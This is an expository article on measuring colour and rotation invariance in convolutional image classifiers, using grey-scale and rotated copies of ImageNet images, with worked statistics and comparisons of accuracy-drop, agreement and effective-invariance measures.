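# Testing colour and rotation invariance of convolutional networks with transformed image copies

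## Convolutional networks, transformed copies and invariance

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns one name from a fixed list of classes, such as strawberry, zebra or lifeboat. Most classifiers in this research are convolutional networks, which get their settings from training on labelled photographs. No programmer specifies which properties of a photograph the network should use, so researchers have to find out afterwards which ones it does use. One easy way is to alter the test images and run the network again. A *transformed copy* is a test image altered in one controlled way, with its label kept. The two alterations considered here are rotating the image and removing its colour.

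If a network labels strawberries correctly in colour but wrongly in grey, it presumably relies partly on colour to recognise them. Similarly, a network that labels zebras correctly whichever way up they are presumably doesn't rely on their orientation. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) made these comparisons for each of a thousand classes in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, but how far the results justify such inferences is an open question.

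### From pixels to class probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These grids are the image's channels. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, and each filter is a small grid of weights, perhaps three positions by three, with a separate set of weights for every channel. The layer lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and records the sum. Then it moves the filter along and repeats. Cohen and Welling (2016), in *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, write the operation as

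[f ⋆ ψ](x) = Σ_y Σₖ fₖ(y) ψₖ(y − x)

where fₖ(y) is the value of channel k at pixel y, ψₖ holds the filter's weights for that channel, and x is the filter's position. The resulting grid of sums is a feature map.

For example, a single-channel filter might have three identical rows of −1, 0, 1. Over a patch with two black columns (value 0) and a white column on the right (value 1), each row contributes 1 and the sum is 3. Over a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0. The filter therefore detects vertical edges that go from dark on the left to light on the right.

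The network then applies an activation function, usually one that replaces negative sums with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to one large convolution. Networks also shrink the feature maps, either by pooling (for example, keeping the largest value in each two-by-two block) or by moving the filter two pixels at a time (a stride of two). The next layer filters the stack of feature maps as the first layer filtered the three colour channels. Each number in a deep layer depends on a large area of the photograph and on several rounds of filtering, so it can reflect far more complicated patterns than an edge.

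A *unit* is one element of a layer that gives a number, or a map of numbers, for each image. The last layer has one unit per class, and its outputs are raw scores. The softmax function turns scores z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The network predicts the first class, and its *confidence*, the probability it assigns to the class it predicts, is 0.84.

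A *feature* is the image property to which a unit, or a group of units, responds. For example, Alsallakh and colleagues picked out the four units most relevant to the strawberry class in an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network from Google. One responded to red objects, two to dotted or bumpy ones, and one to natural objects of roughly triangular shape. The researchers inferred these descriptions by collecting the photographs that produced each unit's strongest responses, with maps of the regions responsible, and identifying what the photographs had in common. A unit described as "red" because its nine photographs all show red objects could instead be responding to something that accompanies redness in those nine.

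### ImageNet and the scoring of a class

Nearly all the relevant tests use the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) benchmark. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues built it from photographs found through Flickr and other search engines, and paid workers to check each label (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). It has 1,000 classes and one label per image. The version in use since 2012 contains 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images. The organisers do not release the test labels, so researchers commonly use the validation images as their test set, as *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) still does.

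The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. No class is an ancestor of another, but some are closely related. For example, 120 of the thousand classes are dog breeds.

*Class accuracy*, also called *recall*, is the share of a class's test images that the network labels correctly. In a class with 50 test images, each image counts for two percentage points. Suppose a network correctly labels 40 of the 50 strawberry images and also labels 8 images of other things as strawberries. Its class accuracy is 40/50, or 80%. *Precision* is the share of the images given a label that belong to that class. Here the network labelled 48 images as strawberries and 40 of them were, so its precision is 40/48, or about 83%.

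Suppose that on grey copies the network labels only 20 strawberries correctly and mislabels 2 other images as strawberries. Class accuracy has fallen to 40%, an *accuracy drop* of 40 percentage points, but precision has risen to 20/22, or 91%. Anyone reporting that grey images "hurt" a class therefore needs to specify whether they mean accuracy or precision.

The hierarchy also allows a more lenient *group-level score*, which counts a prediction as right if it falls in the correct group of classes. If 12 of the 30 misplaced grey strawberries are classified as other kinds of fruit, recall for those 50 images is 40% by class and 64% by group. The group-level score can stay the same even when the network confuses many of the classes within a group.

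### Grey-scale copies and quarter turns

The usual recipe for removing colour replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with a single weighted sum:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

The weights come from a television standard, the International Telecommunication Union's *Studio encoding parameters of digital television* (2011), which uses them to construct the brightness signal. According to the course site e2eml.school, the image software MATLAB, Pillow and OpenCV all follow this standard. The weights add up to 1, so white stays white. Green has the largest weight and blue the smallest.

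A network trained on colour images needs three input channels, so testers copy Y into all three. PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, has an option that does this. The result is a *grey-scale copy*, which keeps each pixel's brightness but drops its hue and saturation.

Converting a photograph to grey removes some boundaries as well as the hue. Full red (R = 1, the others 0) becomes a grey value of 0.299, and so does a green of about half strength (G = 0.509, the others 0). A red patch on that green background therefore loses its outline in the grey copy.

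A *quarter turn* is a rotation by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. It rearranges the pixels of a square image without changing their values, so every colour is preserved. In an n by n grid with rows and columns numbered from zero, a clockwise turn of 90 degrees moves the pixel in row r and column c to row c and column n − 1 − r. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, use only flips and a transpose (an exchange of rows and columns) to carry out the turns, and they note that this leaves no easily detectable traces in the image. For other angles, the software must compute new pixel values and fill empty corners.

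### Invariance and equivariance

Let T be a transformation, such as a quarter turn, and let f be anything one computes from an image x. Then f is *invariant* to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x) for every x.

It is *equivariant* if its output changes in a predictable way, that is, if there is some transformation T′ of the output for which

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)) for every x.

The average brightness of a square photograph is invariant to a quarter turn, because rearranging pixels does not change their average. The location of its brightest pixel is equivariant, because it moves to the place given by the rule for rows and columns above. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which T′ leaves the output unchanged. Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023) note in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* that this makes invariance easier to measure than equivariance, since it doesn't require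 working out T′.

Ideally, a classifier is equivariant in its middle layers and invariant at its output. Cohen and Welling explain that invariance in the early layers would be harmful. If the responses to an eye and a mouth stayed the same wherever the eye and mouth were, later layers could not distinguish a face from a jumble of its parts. Invariance is also not enough to make a classifier useful, since a network that labelled every photograph "dog" would be invariant to every transformation.

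The definitions require the property to hold for every x, and no real network meets that standard for rotation. In practice, researchers ask how closely a network meets it, and for which images. In *Studying Invariances of Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Bunne, Rahmann and Wolf (2018) gradually rotated the images of a class and plotted the average softmax output. The average stayed flat for oranges, roughly as one would expect for a round fruit, but the outputs for individual images could have risen and fallen in ways that cancelled out.

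### Why shifts are easier than rotation or colour

Convolution has one symmetry built in. If the image moves by t pixels, a change of variable in the sum (with the channels left out for brevity) gives

Σ_y f(y − t) ψ(y − x) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(y − (x − t)) = [f ⋆ ψ](x − t)

which is the old feature map moved by t. The same filter visits every position, so it finds the same edge wherever the edge has gone, at least away from the borders. Adding up the whole map at the end discards the position and leaves a number that is invariant to shifts.

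In real networks, the argument fails at the strides and pooling layers. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, give the example of a unit that responds only when some part of an object lies exactly under its centre. With a stride of two, the unit responds only if that part is on an even pixel. Exact invariance then holds only for shifts by a multiple of the network's total subsampling factor. In one of their networks that factor is 60, so exact invariance holds for about one in 3,600 possible shifts.

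They also measured how often shifting an image by a single pixel, which people cannot see, changed the predicted class, using 1,000 ImageNet images per network. In the networks they tabulate, the class changed for roughly 5% to 14% of ordinary crops. It changed for 11% to 29% of images when they were shrunk and placed on a black background. Normal training includes nothing like the second set-up, so the lower range is a fairer guide to everyday behaviour.

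Later designs fix much of this. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, blurs the feature maps before shrinking them, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) reports predictions that stay the same under shifts in 100% of cases, and *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) extends the guarantee to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Most tests with grey or rotated images use standard networks, which have none of these fixes.

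Convolutional networks don't have even this approximate guarantee for rotation. If the black-and-white patch from the earlier example is turned by 90 degrees, the white column becomes a white row, and the vertical-edge filter gives 0 instead of 3. Cohen and Welling prove that filtering a turned image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way, and then turning the output. Without that turned filter, the network has no matching response. If training happens to produce all four turned versions of a filter, the stack of maps as a whole is equivariant to quarter turns, although no single map is. Designers can also build in the turned versions, as Cohen and Welling do. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2020) does this for microscope images of tissue, and *E(2)-Equivariant Features in Machine Learning for Morphological Classification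 of Radio Galaxies* (2024) does it for images of objects in the sky, which have no right way up.

A convolutional filter can respond differently to a coloured image and its grey copy. Suppose a first-layer filter has weights a, b and c for red, green and blue at some position. A coloured pixel contributes aR + bG + cB to the sum, and its grey copy contributes (a + b + c)Y. The two agree for every possible colour only if a, b and c are in the ratio 0.299 to 0.587 to 0.114, and the design of a convolutional layer does not favour that ratio. A filter whose three weights add up to zero at every position (red minus green, for instance) gives zero over any grey image. Later layers may or may not make up for the loss.

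So if a standard network copes with grey or rotated images, it learned to do so in training. It could have learned this from *augmentation*, the addition of transformed copies to the training images, or from the original photographs, if a class already appears in them in many colours or at many angles. Augmentation by random cropping and resizing is routine, but does nothing directly for colour or quarter turns. Even for the transformations that augmentation covers, Azulay and Weiss found that networks become invariant only for images very similar to typical training images. *Roto-Translation Equivariant Convolutional Networks* argues that augmentation uses up network capacity without guaranteeing invariance.

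### What counts as evidence

The network's design does not settle whether it is invariant, so this has to be measured, and there are three possible measures. One is class accuracy on the originals and on the copies. Another is whether the two predictions agree, right or wrong, which needs no labels. The third is the responses of the units inside the network. These measures can give different results. A network that calls a strawberry a tomato both in colour and in grey has perfect agreement and zero accuracy, and its units may have responded quite differently to the two images. The dispute is over which measure is the right evidence of invariance.

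## The case for reading features from class accuracy

Class accuracy is the most direct of these measures. If a network classifies most lifeboats correctly in colour but few in grey, the obvious explanation is that it was using their colour. Alsallakh and colleagues made the fullest case for this reading in 2017. Their figures are now out of date, since they tested GoogLeNet, which was already three years old. The method is still useful because it needs only labelled images and the network's predictions, so it works on any classifier.

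### How the test works

They ran the test in Blocks, their own program for inspecting a classifier's errors. It has four linked views. One draws the class hierarchy as nested rectangles. Another is a confusion matrix, with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, where each cell off the diagonal counts the images of one class that the network assigned to another. A response map shows the average response of each unit in a chosen layer to each class, and a sample viewer shows the images themselves.

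The hierarchy, the confusion matrix and the response map all list the classes in the same WordNet order, so related classes sit next to each other. In the public networks the researchers examined, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks of the matrix, one for natural objects such as plants and animals and the other for artefacts such as vehicles and devices. The networks rarely confused natural objects with artefacts.

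The colour test went as follows:

1. Run GoogLeNet on the ILSVRC validation images and record the predicted class of each.
2. Convert every image to grey and run the same network again, with no retraining.
3. Compute the group-level score of each group in the hierarchy for both runs and subtract. Blocks colours a group's rectangle red if its score fell.
4. Use the confusion matrix to find out where the lost images went.
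5. Look through the training images of the groups that fell and of those that did not, and look for a difference that could explain the result.

For orientation, they rotated the images by 90 degrees and compared the scores in the same way.

### What the scores did

| Group or class | Copy | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dishes | grey | −67 |
| Fruits | grey | −60 |
| Vegetables | grey | −43 |
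| Wheeled vehicles | grey | −3 |
| Structures | grey | −3 |
| Measuring instruments | grey | −1 |
| Electronic equipment | grey | 0 |
| Seats | grey | 0 |
| Lifeboats (one class) | grey | −84 |
| Tennis balls (one class) | grey | −58 |
| Jack-o'-lanterns (one class) | grey | −48 |
| Lipsticks (one class) | grey | −42 |
| Vehicles | quarter turn | −55 |
| Buildings | quarter turn | −50 |
| Hoofed mammals | quarter turn | −45 |
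| Aquatic birds | quarter turn | −39 |
| Invertebrates | quarter turn | −4 |

The case for reading features from these figures rests on the differences between the rows. Converting the images to grey lowered accuracy by 67 points for dishes and not at all for seats. Grey images are somewhat unusual for a network trained on colour photographs, and that alone might cause some errors. But the seats act as a rough control group, because if unfamiliarity were the whole explanation, their accuracy should have fallen too.

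The two alterations also affect different classes. Wheeled vehicles lost 3 points in grey, while vehicles as a whole (a wider group) lost 55 when rotated. Fruits and vegetables lost heavily in grey, but Alsallakh and colleagues list various produce classes among those that survive rotation. So the test can't just be picking out classes that are difficult for the network in general.

The network mostly assigned the grey food images to other groups, including tableware, cookware, containers, coverings, fungi and fishes. Labelling a piece of fruit as cookware confuses a natural object with an artefact, which the networks seldom did in colour. Without colour, the network may have had little left to identify the food by. The way the images are labelled may also explain some of these errors. Photographs of food often include a bowl or a plate, and ImageNet allows only one label per image, so a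 network that can no longer identify the soup may correctly identify the bowl and still be marked wrong. The food is harder to recognise in grey under either explanation, but the second makes the predictions look much less random.

### The explanation from the training images

Alsallakh and colleagues explain nearly all of this by proposing that a network comes to rely on whatever the training images of a class have in common. Electronic equipment, seats and wheeled vehicles come in many colours, so the network had to recognise them by other features. Lifeboats, tennis balls, jack-o'-lanterns and lipsticks each had a particular colour in the training images, and the researchers say the network used that colour even where the object also had a distinctive shape.

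The researchers apply the same idea to rotation. Vehicles and buildings nearly always appear the same way up in the training set, and so do most of the hoofed mammals and aquatic birds. Invertebrates appear at many angles, and their score barely changed. Some classes didn't need varied training images because the object looks similar when rotated. Balls and many flowers are round, and the researchers credit the zebra's robustness to its texture and colour.

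This explanation came from looking at training images after the results were in, so it needs a separate test. The finding on vehicles has independent support. *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018) tested Inception-v3, a later network from the GoogLeNet family, on images of objects rotated in three dimensions. In that study, 83% of the sampled poses caused errors on all 15 four-wheeled vehicles, and a rotation of about 8 degrees could be enough to change a correct answer. Tilting a fire truck in space differs from turning a photograph of it, since a tilt can reveal the roof or the underside. Still, in both experiments the networks recognised vehicles easily only in familiar positions.

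### The strawberry units

An accuracy drop by itself can't identify the feature that the network was using. For strawberries, Alsallakh and colleagues looked for it inside the network, in the four units described earlier. Blocks ranks units by how well they separate a group of classes from everything else. For a unit N and a group G, the relevance is

R = Q₁/₄(responses of N to images in G) / Q₃/₄(responses of N to all other images)

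where Q₁/₄ is the value that a quarter of the responses fall below, and Q₃/₄ the value that three quarters fall below. Suppose three quarters of strawberry photographs produce a response of at least 8 from some unit, and three quarters of all other photographs produce at most 2. The unit's relevance to strawberries is then 8/2, or 4. Using quartiles means that a few extreme images can't dominate the ranking.

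The unit that responds to red objects ranked first for strawberries, ahead of the two for dots and bumps and the one for triangular shapes. The researchers conclude that the network recognises strawberries by colour, texture and shape, in that order of importance. They also found that grey strawberries do not activate the red unit, and that the network often misclassifies them.

The researchers' best evidence comes from unaltered colour photographs of unripe strawberries, which also fail to activate the red unit and often get the wrong label. Converting images to grey can't have caused these failures, so they point to the lack of red as the cause. However, the researchers do not report how many of the photographs were mislabelled or how the other three units responded to them, and they did not switch off the red unit to test whether errors follow.

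### What the test is for

The researchers wanted to help people who assemble training sets. The test identifies classes whose accuracy drops without colour, and those people can then add grey versions of their training images or more photographs of the objects in other colours. If nearly all the lifeboats in the training set are orange, for example, they can add some that aren't. Alsallakh and colleagues also suggest changing the network to imitate the rods and cones of the eye, which handle brightness and colour separately. They report no experiment on either remedy.

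Weak evidence is enough for this use, because a curator who checks a class on the basis of a misleading score loses only a few minutes looking at photographs. The same score is much weaker support for a claim about how the network recognises that class.

The researchers make an exception for classes with an intrinsic colour that are otherwise hard to tell from similar classes, such as green snakes. A network that ignores colour might do well on lifeboats, but it would have trouble separating a green snake from other snakes of the same shape.

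*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) illustrates the risk with models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The baseline model's success rate fell to near zero on grey images. A model trained with simple augmentation against changes in lighting succeeded about 90% of the time on one set of tasks, with or without colour. The researchers call this a flaw despite the small drop, because they conclude that the model had learned to ignore colour altogether. Standard tasks rarely require a robot to choose between two objects that differ only in colour, so the loss went unnoticed there. A small drop on grey images is therefore desirable only if the task doesn't need colour.

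### Precision, recall and the grey lemon

Alsallakh and colleagues describe their grey-scale figures as changes in "group-level precision", but elsewhere they use the term "accuracy". The accuracy of a group or class normally means its recall, not its precision.

Removing colour can lower recall much more than precision. Suppose ten fruit classes contain 500 images in total. In colour, the network classifies 450 of them as fruit, along with 50 images of other things, so precision and recall are both 90%. In grey, it classifies only 150 of the fruit images as fruit, along with the same 50 other images. Recall falls by 60 points, to 30%, but precision falls by only 15, to 75%. For precision to fall by 60 points as well, the number of other images classified as fruit would have to rise from 50 to 350.

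The researchers describe fruit images being misclassified into other groups, but not a comparable number of other images being misclassified as fruit. Their group figures are therefore probably recall. The single-class figures of 84, 58, 48 and 42 are also consistent with this, because they are all multiples of two, and with 50 images per class, each image changes class accuracy by two percentage points.

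A larger problem is that a group-level score ignores confusions inside the group. Suppose a network is tested on 50 images of lemons. In colour, it labels 42 as lemons, 3 as other fruit and 5 as something else. In grey, it labels 20 as lemons, 25 as other fruit (mostly oranges) and 5 as something else. Class accuracy drops from 84% to 40%, but the group-level score is 90% both times because it counts any fruit label as correct.

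So the score is least sensitive among classes that share a shape, where colour is likely to matter most. For example, if the network classifies a grey copy of a green snake as another kind of snake, the score for snakes doesn't change. The zero for electronic equipment means that, on balance, few images left the group, but the network may still have confused many of the devices in it. The researchers write that most artefact classes, as well as groups, changed little, but the figures they give for the stable cases are all for groups.

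Group accuracy also depends on how broad the group is. Invertebrates are a broad group, so a rotated beetle that the network labels as a spider still counts as correct. Aquatic birds are a narrower group, and a rotated duck labelled as a hen counts as an error. This difference in breadth, rather than a difference in rotation invariance, could explain some of the gap between a 4-point drop and a 39-point drop. Comparing class accuracy, or groups of similar breadth, would avoid the problem.

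The hierarchy also has faults. The researchers found that ImageNet puts fruit and edible fruit in different branches, and that the network often confuses the two groups. Some images counted as leaving the fruit group may therefore have been classified as another fruit. They also found classes that overlap or duplicate each other, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and estimate that such problems affect about 5% of classes. When two classes mean the same thing, a slight change to the images could switch many predictions from one name to the other. The resulting drop in class accuracy would not be evidence of how the network recognises the object.

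### How much can 50 images establish?

Running the same network on the same 50 images gives the same answers every time. The uncertainty comes from the choice of images, since another 50 photographs of the same class would give a somewhat different result. Suppose a network gets 40 of 50 images right in colour and 34 right in grey, a drop of 12 points. Behind those totals might be the following counts:

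| | Right in grey | Wrong in grey |
|---|---|---|
| Right in colour | 31 | 9 |
| Wrong in colour | 3 | 7 |

The network lost 9 images and gained 3. The other 38 came out the same way both times and don't help to decide whether grey images are harder. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, therefore uses only the 12 that changed. It starts from the assumption that losses and gains are equally likely, as if each changed image were the toss of a fair coin. The probability of 3 or fewer gains in 12 tosses is

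(1 + 12 + 66 + 220) / 2¹² = 299/4096 ≈ 0.073

An equally uneven split in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the test doubles the one-sided probability to get a p-value of about 0.15. If removing colour made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 15% of the time. That is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the 12-point drop may be due to chance.

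This exact version of the test is rather strict. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares five versions and recommends against this one, preferring either a more complicated exact test or the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. Here that probability is 220/4096, or 0.054, which leaves a mid-p-value of about 0.09. *TRIAGE*, a review of evaluation methods for clinical AI, also describes the mid-p version as often preferable for small and moderate samples. The drop does not reach the threshold with either the exact or the mid-p version.

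Colour may still matter for this class. A rough 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 25, so the true effect could be zero or large. Fagerland and colleagues calculated that, averaged over their settings, the mid-p test needs about 43 pairs to detect a real change of 25 points 80% of the time, and about 104 pairs for a change of 15. They warn against planning a study from these averages, but the figures illustrate how little we can learn about moderate drops from 50 images.

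The same 12-point drop could also have come from 6 images lost and none gained. The exact p-value would then be 2/2⁶, or about 0.03, which is below the threshold. Readers can't tell these cases apart from the two accuracies alone, and Alsallakh and colleagues published only net changes. They could have used Blocks to find the numbers of lost and gained images, because it lets users load several sets of results and filter for images that the network classified correctly in all of them. Counting these images already means comparing predictions image by image, and a score called effective invariance does this without labels.

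Group scores have much less sampling error than class scores. If ten classes each lost 9 images and gained 3, the group would have lost 90 and gained 30, assuming every change moved an image into or out of the group. A split that uneven would almost never happen by chance. However, group scores don't show the confusions described above.

The test also treats the trained network as fixed. Training GoogLeNet again from a different random start would give a network with slightly different strengths and weaknesses, and adding test images would not account for this variation.

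### A thousand classes at once

Testing every ImageNet class requires a thousand of these tests. With a threshold of 0.05, up to about 50 classes could appear to change even if removing colour had no average effect on any of them. The actual number would probably be lower, because with small samples the tests produce false alarms less often than the threshold allows. For samples of 35 to 60 pairs, Fagerland and colleagues found average false-alarm rates of 2.1% for the exact test and 3.7% for the mid-p test, which would mean about 21 or 37 false alarms in a thousand classes.

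The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00005 here. To pass the exact test at that level, a class must lose at least 16 images and gain none, a drop of at least 32 points. The correction guards well against false alarms but would miss many classes with real drops of 15 or 20 points.

The most extreme 2017 results pass easily. Lifeboats had a net loss of 42 images out of 50. Even if the network gained as many images as possible given that total (46 lost and 4 gained), the p-value would be less than one in a billion. Tennis balls, with a net loss of 29, also pass under every possible split. Lipsticks, with a net loss of 21, pass only if the network gained no more than 3 images, which is plausible but unreported.

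Rankings need more caution. Suppose that every class truly lost 10 points, and that each measured drop had a standard error of about 7 points, roughly as in the worked example. Across a thousand classes, the measured results would range from a gain of about 12 points to a loss of about 32. The classes at the two ends of the list would look "colour-invariant" and "colour-sensitive" even though their true drops were the same. Sampling error could easily explain why one class lost 15 points and another lost 5, but it can't explain drops of 84 and 58 points, which are well outside that range.

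### Has anyone repeated it?

Nobody appears to have repeated the full class-by-class comparison, with both grey and rotated copies, on a model introduced in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), which measured the effect of grey images on each of the thousand ImageNet classes. But it used a newly trained ResNet-50, a design from the mid-2010s, and did not rotate whole images. The classes it lists as unusually dependent on colour include sunglasses and ladles but no foods.

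They also used a different scale. Burgert and colleagues report relative accuracy, which is

(accuracy on altered images − chance) / (accuracy on originals − chance)

With a thousand classes, chance accuracy is 0.1% and hardly matters. A class that falls from 90% to 70% and one that falls from 40% to 20% both drop by 20 points, but their relative accuracies are about 0.78 and 0.50. The drop in points and the relative accuracy can therefore rank the same classes differently, so a disagreement between the 2017 and 2025 lists doesn't necessarily mean that the networks differ.

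Other recent tests report only broader results. *The Shape of Events* (2026) gives the overall accuracy of nine models on grey copies of the ImageNet validation images. The model with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, scored roughly 13 points below the baseline. The best score came from a model trained to imitate a network that had received no colour information. Training methods evidently have a large effect on accuracy without colour, so GoogLeNet's weak classes may not be the weak classes of newer models.

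For rotation, *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested whether models that handle both images and text could recognise rotations of 10 to 90 degrees, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 98.9% on photographs and 95.6% on sketches, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 57.4% and 53.4%. The paper breaks these results down by image style, not object class. Recognising a rotation is also a different task from naming the rotated object, so a high score here does not imply a small accuracy drop on rotated vehicles.

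## The case for comparing predictions

The definition of invariance, f(T(x)) = f(x), contains no label, so invariance does not depend on whether the network's output is correct. The obvious way to measure it is to compare the network's predictions for the original and transformed images. An accuracy drop is calculated by comparing each prediction with a label and subtracting the totals, so it does not show which images' predictions changed. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, add that accuracy drops may be adequate for studying one model but are of limited use for comparing the invariance of several.

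### Changed answers behind a level accuracy

Suppose a network labels 40 of 50 zebra images correctly when they are upright and 40 when they are turned by 90 degrees. The accuracy drop is zero, but the counts behind it might be these:

| | Right when turned | Wrong when turned |
|---|---|---|
| Right when upright | 32 | 8 |
| Wrong when upright | 8 | 2 |

The network changed its answer on at least 16 of the 50 images. It may also have changed from one wrong answer to another on the 2 images it got wrong both times.

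Many changes do cancel out in practice. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (2026) counts them for models that answer questions about images. After training with a standard method, rotating the images turned 65 right answers into wrong ones and 55 wrong answers into right ones. The reported percentages imply about 750 image pairs, so about 16% of the answers switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by little more than one percentage point. A training method designed to keep answers consistent across views cut the switches from 120 to 94.

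A class that the network always gets wrong causes the opposite problem. Suppose a network gives every "sunglass" image the duplicate label "sunglasses", both in colour and in grey. Its accuracy on the class is zero in both cases, so the drop is zero. The drop would also be zero if the 50 grey copies had received 50 different wrong labels. Only comparing the predictions can distinguish these two outcomes. More generally, a class that starts at 30% accuracy can't lose more than 30 points, however many of its predictions change.

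*Prediction agreement* is the share of images for which the original and the copy get the same predicted class:

A = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) = ŷ(T(xᵢ))]

where ŷ is the predicted class and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the zebras, A is between 64% and 68%, depending on the two images that were wrong both times. Azulay and Weiss used the same measure in reverse when they counted how often a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class.

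Agreement also limits how far accuracy can drop, because an image can only go from right to wrong if its prediction changes. The drop is therefore at most 1 − A. For example, 95% agreement on grey copies means that accuracy on those images fell by at most 5 points, and establishing this requires no labels. Conversely, GoogLeNet's 84-point drop on grey lifeboats means that its prediction changed on at least 84% of them.

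However, high agreement does not imply high accuracy. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models on eye charts whose symbols all faced the same way. In its fast mode, Grok reported a single direction for the whole chart 98% of the time, but its accuracy was 64.1%. This test compared answers within one chart rather than across transformed copies, but checking agreement between copies would miss the same kind of error.

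### Chance agreement and multiple copies

Two accurate classifiers will agree on many images even if they work in unrelated ways, simply because both are usually right. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of networks with those of people, corrects for this with Cohen's kappa. *LAION-C* (2025), an image benchmark, uses the same formula:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of images that both classifiers got right or both got wrong, and pₑ is the share expected if their errors were independent. In the earlier example, the network got 40 of 50 images right in colour and 34 right in grey, with 31 right both times and 7 wrong both times, so pₒ is 38/50, or 0.76. Independent errors at those accuracies would give a pₑ of 0.80 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32, or about 0.61, which is most of the observed agreement. κ is therefore about 0.39.

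This version of kappa needs labels, and it measures whether the images that are hard to classify in colour are also hard in grey. The uncorrected agreement is the right figure for how often removing colour changes the network's prediction.

One copy per image may also be too few. Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, make ten randomly altered copies of each test example and record the share that get the model's most common prediction. If the model labels seven copies of a strawberry image "strawberry" and three "tomato", the score is 0.7. In tests on more than 3,000 image and text models, this score predicted accuracy on unfamiliar data better than the alternatives in nearly every comparison. However, the score leaves out the original, so it would be 1 even if every copy got the same label and the original got a different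 one.

### Comparing whole probability vectors

Agreement uses only the top class. Suppose a two-class network's probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The prediction changes, although the probabilities hardly do. If they go from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.51, 0.49), the prediction stays the same, but the network has lost nearly all its confidence.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares all the probabilities. To compute it, average the two vectors, measure how far each vector is from that average, and take the mean of the two results. For vectors p and q with average m = (p + q)/2,

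JS(p, q) = ½ Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Each sum is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With natural logarithms, JS ranges from 0 for identical vectors to about 0.69 for vectors with no class in common. JS is 0.0002 for the first pair above and 0.19 for the second, so JS and agreement rank the two pairs in opposite orders.

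*Confidence from Invariance to Image Transformations* (2018) proposed using such divergences to detect errors. If correct predictions are more stable than wrong ones, a large divergence between the predictions for an image and its copy suggests that the original prediction may be wrong.

### Effective invariance

Deng and colleagues consider both measures inadequate, agreement because it leaves out confidence and JS because it doesn't check whether the predicted class is the same. Their alternative is *effective invariance*:

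EI = √(p̂ · p̂ₜ) if the two predicted classes are the same, and 0 otherwise

where p̂ is the confidence on the original and p̂ₜ the confidence on the copy. If the network predicts "strawberry" both times, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the score is √0.63, or about 0.79. If it predicts "strawberry" and then "tomato" with the same confidences, the score is 0. A model's score is the mean over all test images and, for rotation, over the three quarter turns.

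(A diagram in the paper seems to leave out the square root. It gives a score of 0.112 for an example with four classes, where the top probability is always at least 0.25 and the formula can't give less than that.)

They include confidence because they don't think a network should count as highly invariant when it gives the same answer twice with low confidence. They also show that JS can give better (lower) scores to networks with low confidence. For example, a network might give four classes probabilities of (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) for an image and (0.24, 0.28, 0.24, 0.24) for its copy. The predicted class changes, but JS is only 0.0015. For the strawberry with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, JS is 0.032 if the remaining probability is spread evenly over three other classes, which is about twenty times higher. Effective invariance is 0 for the first pair and 0.79 for the second, so it ranks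 them in the opposite order.

Whether the JS result is a clear error, as Deng and colleagues say, depends on what f stands for in the definition. If f is the vector of probabilities, the unsure network did keep its output almost constant, and JS is correct. If f is the predicted class, agreement is the direct measure. Effective invariance doesn't match either choice, because confidence affects the score even when the output hasn't changed. It therefore has to be justified by its usefulness, and the evidence for that is its correlation with accuracy.

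### The study of 150 models

Deng and colleagues computed the score for 150 ImageNet models. One hundred had been trained only on ImageNet, 15 had also been trained on large collections of unlabelled images, and 35 had been pretrained on larger datasets. The designs ranged from older convolutional networks to the vision transformers of the time. The eight test sets were the ImageNet validation images, three re-collected versions of them, and one set each of sketches, blurred images, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because an earlier network had misclassified them.

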